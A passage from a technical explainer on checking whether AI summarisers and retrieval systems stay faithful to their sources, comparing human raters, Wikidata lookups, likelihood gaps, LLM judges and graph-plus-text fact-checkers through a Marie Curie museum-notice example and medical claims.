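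The predictions for the two absent claims are less certain. Liu and Chu also gave models a statement of opinion and scored the opposite opinion on the same topic. Although the opposite opinion wasn't in the prompt, it gained roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. A notice about an exhibition might likewise make "Admission was free" more probable. Opinion statements repeated from the prompt gained less as models got larger (3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 in the largest), so a larger scoring model may separate copied sentences from merely related ones less clearly.

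### Which disagreements are informative?

The rater correctly marks the Kraków claim as supported by the notice, and the lookup correctly marks it as false. Together, these results show that the error is in the notice, so the museum should correct its text. Retraining the model to follow its context more closely wouldn't help. For the two prizes, the disagreement shows that the model added a correct fact from outside the notice. Some users would welcome this, but it would be a fault in a summary that is supposed to contain only information from the notice.

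The gap for the claim about the first woman can be small even though the notice supports the claim, because the scoring model would assign it a high probability without the notice. The claim is therefore poor evidence that the system used the notice.

For the 12,000 visitors, "supported" and "unverifiable" don't conflict at all, unless the evaluator counts missing triples as false.

Other disagreements come from mistakes in the checking:

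- A rater who knows that Curie was born in Warsaw might reject the Kraków claim, although the task is to compare it with the notice.
- The software might link "Marie Curie" to the statue of her in Warsaw, which has no place of birth, and return "unverifiable".
- Someone might read a moderate gap for free admission as evidence that the notice mentions it.
- An LLM judge might accept the two prizes because it remembers them.

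The judge's mistake is hard to notice because the claim is true. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes that high accuracy doesn't show whether a checker used the evidence or its memory. It proposes removing the evidence in stages and seeing how the verdicts change. In the museum example, the evaluator could delete the sentence about Curie and have the judge check the first-woman claim again. If the judge still calls the claim supported, its other verdicts on well-known facts are suspect too.

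Raters can also disagree about the two prizes because some allow common knowledge and others don't. The instructions should specify whether it is allowed, just as they should resolve other disputed labels.

The next table adds three errors to two of the claims above. The last column again shows predicted results for an evaluator who flags sentences with small gaps.

| Problem in the answer | Rater with the notice | Wikidata lookup | Likelihood gap |
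|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads the notice: "21,000 visitors" | Catches it | Misses it | Probably misses it, because the other words match the notice |
| It repeats the notice's error: "born in Kraków" | Accepts it, correctly for a test of support | Catches it | Misses it |
| It adds a false fact that Wikidata covers: "She died in 1944" | Catches it as absent | Catches it as false | Probably catches it |
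| It adds a local detail: "Admission was free" | Catches it as absent | Can't decide | Uncertain |
| It cites the notice for a fact the model took from memory | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it, but may also flag facts the model did take from the notice |

A score for the whole sentence can hide the misread number. The notice makes "exhibition", "drew" and "visitors" more probable, and these gains can outweigh a fall in the probability of "21,000". Scoring each token separately would give the evaluator a better chance of finding the error.

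### Does it help to combine graph facts with text?

Some systems search both a graph and written sources and return a single verdict. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* compares several versions of one, called WKGFC. The full version searches Wikidata first and turns to the web if it finds too little. It converts useful sentences from web pages into triples or notes and adds them to the facts from Wikidata. The scores are balanced accuracy:

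| Dataset | Claims | Wikidata only | Web only | Both, fixed procedure | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,332 | 72.3% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| HOVER | 1,332 | 56.3% | 66.2% | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| LIAR-New | 200 | 61.8% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.8% |
| AveriTeC | 465 | 63.4% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 73.2% |

FEVER and HOVER contain claims based on Wikipedia, while the claims in LIAR-New and AveriTeC circulated in public and need evidence from the wider web. With a fixed procedure, adding Wikidata to the web search helped considerably on FEVER, made almost no difference on HOVER and LIAR-New, and lowered accuracy by 3 points on AveriTeC.

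The full system beat the web search on all four datasets, but by less than one point on AveriTeC, or only a few claims. Besides combining sources, the full system used a language model to decide what to search for and when to stop, and the researchers had tuned its prompts. These changes raised the accuracy of the Wikidata-only version by 4 to 8 points, so they might also have improved the web-only version. The paper doesn't test a web-only version with them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining the sources. The paper's main results also give the full system higher scores on HOVER (72.8%) and LIAR-New (81.3%) than this comparison does, without explaining the difference.

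Ma and colleagues found that SHARP's accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 13 points when they removed either the graph or the text. SHARP also did better than the same language model given evidence from the same sources in a single pass, so much of the benefit may come from using one source to decide what to look up in another. After retrieving neighbouring facts from the graph, SHARP searched Wikipedia next 60% of the time. But SHARP starts from finished triples, so these results don't include errors made when software extracts claims from an answer.

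Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, tested a combination on full medical answers. Entailment models estimate the probability p that the retrieved passages support a claim, and a medical graph supplies a plausibility score s. The system normally uses p alone. If p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, it combines them:

P = σ(β logit p + (1 − β) logit s)

Here logit x is log[x / (1 − x)], σ is its inverse, and β is the weight of the text. One example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition linked to aspirin in such children, and p is 0.93. The graph's score is 0.05 and the combined score is 0.18, so the system rejects the claim. These numbers imply a β of about 0.26, which gives the graph almost three times the weight of the text.

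Under this rule, the graph can overturn an acceptance but not a rejection. If the graph covered Curie, the rule would probably reject Kraków in the museum answer and leave the two prizes unsupported. A low score wouldn't show whether the notice doesn't support the claim or the claim is false. An evaluator should keep both original verdicts beside the combined one.

In a human check of claims where the graph had changed the verdict, annotators agreed with the combined verdict in 69.8% of cases and with the text-only verdict in 63.4%. The paper's definition implies that the two verdicts always differed, but in that case the percentages couldn't add up to more than 100%. Perhaps the sample also included claims on which the verdicts matched. The paper also reports that the combined verdict alone was right in 31% of cases. If all three figures describe the same sample, the text-only verdict alone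 was right in about 25%, so adding the graph corrected more errors than it introduced, but it still introduced many. The main experiments don't include a version that uses only the graph.

The benefit of the knowledge graph depended on the kind of claim. Among the verdicts that changed, the graph was right in 72% of those about drug side effects and 68% of those about treatments. For general lifestyle claims, it made 23% of verdicts worse because of loose matches between concepts.

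Ji and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the graphs to coverage. With text alone, an average of 29.2% of claims were labelled contradicted. Adding DRKG, which covered 63% of the entity pairs in the claims, raised this to 34.2%, while adding BioPortal, which covered 94%, lowered it to 25.2%. However, they applied the two-threshold rule only with BioPortal. In the breakdown for the checkers they trained themselves, the averages were 19.9% with text alone, 21.1% with DRKG, 20.4% with BioPortal and no thresholds, and 15.0% with BioPortal and the thresholds. Here the thresholds made far more difference than the choice of graph. It is also unclear how the thresholds lowered the share of contradicted claims, since the rule can only reduce a claim's support.

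### Auditing a summariser

A summary should contain only what its source supports, so the audit should start with the source:

1. Split the summary into claims and have an LLM judge or a trained checker compare each one with the source.
2. Have people review the flagged claims and a random sample of the accepted ones.
3. Look up the claims that the reviewers found to be absent, to separate true additions from false ones.

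The lookup comes last because it would approve the two prizes and reject Kraków. Results from *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* support this order. With the source text, GPT-4o scored 76.3% on summaries from SummEval and 66.8% on summaries from AggreFact-CNN. WKGFC, which also runs on GPT-4o but had to find its own evidence, scored 69.8% and 58.4%.

For long sources, a graph built from the source can help find the relevant passages. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), in earlier comparisons ordinary passage search did at least as well as graphs for details and single facts, while graphs helped when several facts had to be combined. In the paper's own experiment, the graph selects passages but the judge reads only the original text, so the verdict isn't based on a triple that has lost a condition or a date.

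The likelihood gap adds little to such an audit when a good judge is available, as Bouke's attempt to combine the two showed.

### Checking medical facts

Here the evaluator needs to check whether a claim is true, because a false claim can harm someone even if the retrieved passages support it. For drug interactions, side effects and contraindications, the evaluator can begin with a medical graph that records these relations. If the claim conflicts with the graph, a clinician should review it even if a passage supports it, as in the aspirin example. If the graph has no entry for the claim, it remains unverified, and the evaluator needs to search current guidelines or studies.

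A confirmed claim also needs that search if an error could be dangerous. On FEVER, 65% of WKGFC's wrong verdicts came after it relied on the first facts from Wikidata without looking further. A matching triple may also omit the dose or the group of patients the claim applies to.

It is better to check advice about diet, sleep or exercise against the text first, because knowledge graphs often represent such claims poorly. The results of Ji and colleagues also suggest that a loose match can do more harm than a missing one. A clinician should then review the claims on which the sources conflict or provide too little evidence.

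The likelihood gap isn't useful here. If a retrieved page recommends the wrong dose, the gap for that dose will probably be large.

### Finding out whether a system reads its documents

To test whether the system's answers depend on the context, the evaluator should alter facts that the system probably already knows and ask it again. A knowledge graph lookup can first confirm that the original value is true and the replacement false. For the museum notice, the evaluator could correct the birthplace to Warsaw in one version and change it to Gdańsk in another. If the system answers Warsaw for the first and Gdańsk for the second, its answers depend on the notice.

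The test also needs a version with an unrelated change. Liu and Chu show why with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Text before the question | Correct answers, base model | Correct answers, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| A true sentence about something else | 45% | 73% |
| A false sentence about the subject of the question | 22% | 55% |

An irrelevant true sentence changed many of the base model's answers. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to a chatbot, fell by 24 points with the false sentence and 6 with the irrelevant one. The 18-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of the false information than the full 24-point drop.

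Next, a rater or judge compares the new answers with the altered documents to see whether the system followed the change or gave a different wrong answer. Finally, the likelihood gap, preferably calculated with probabilities from the system's own model, can identify more claims to test. The number of visitors is a good candidate because a model is unlikely to get it right without the notice. A correct answer about the first woman to win a Nobel Prize is almost no evidence that the system used the notice, since a model could give that answer without it.
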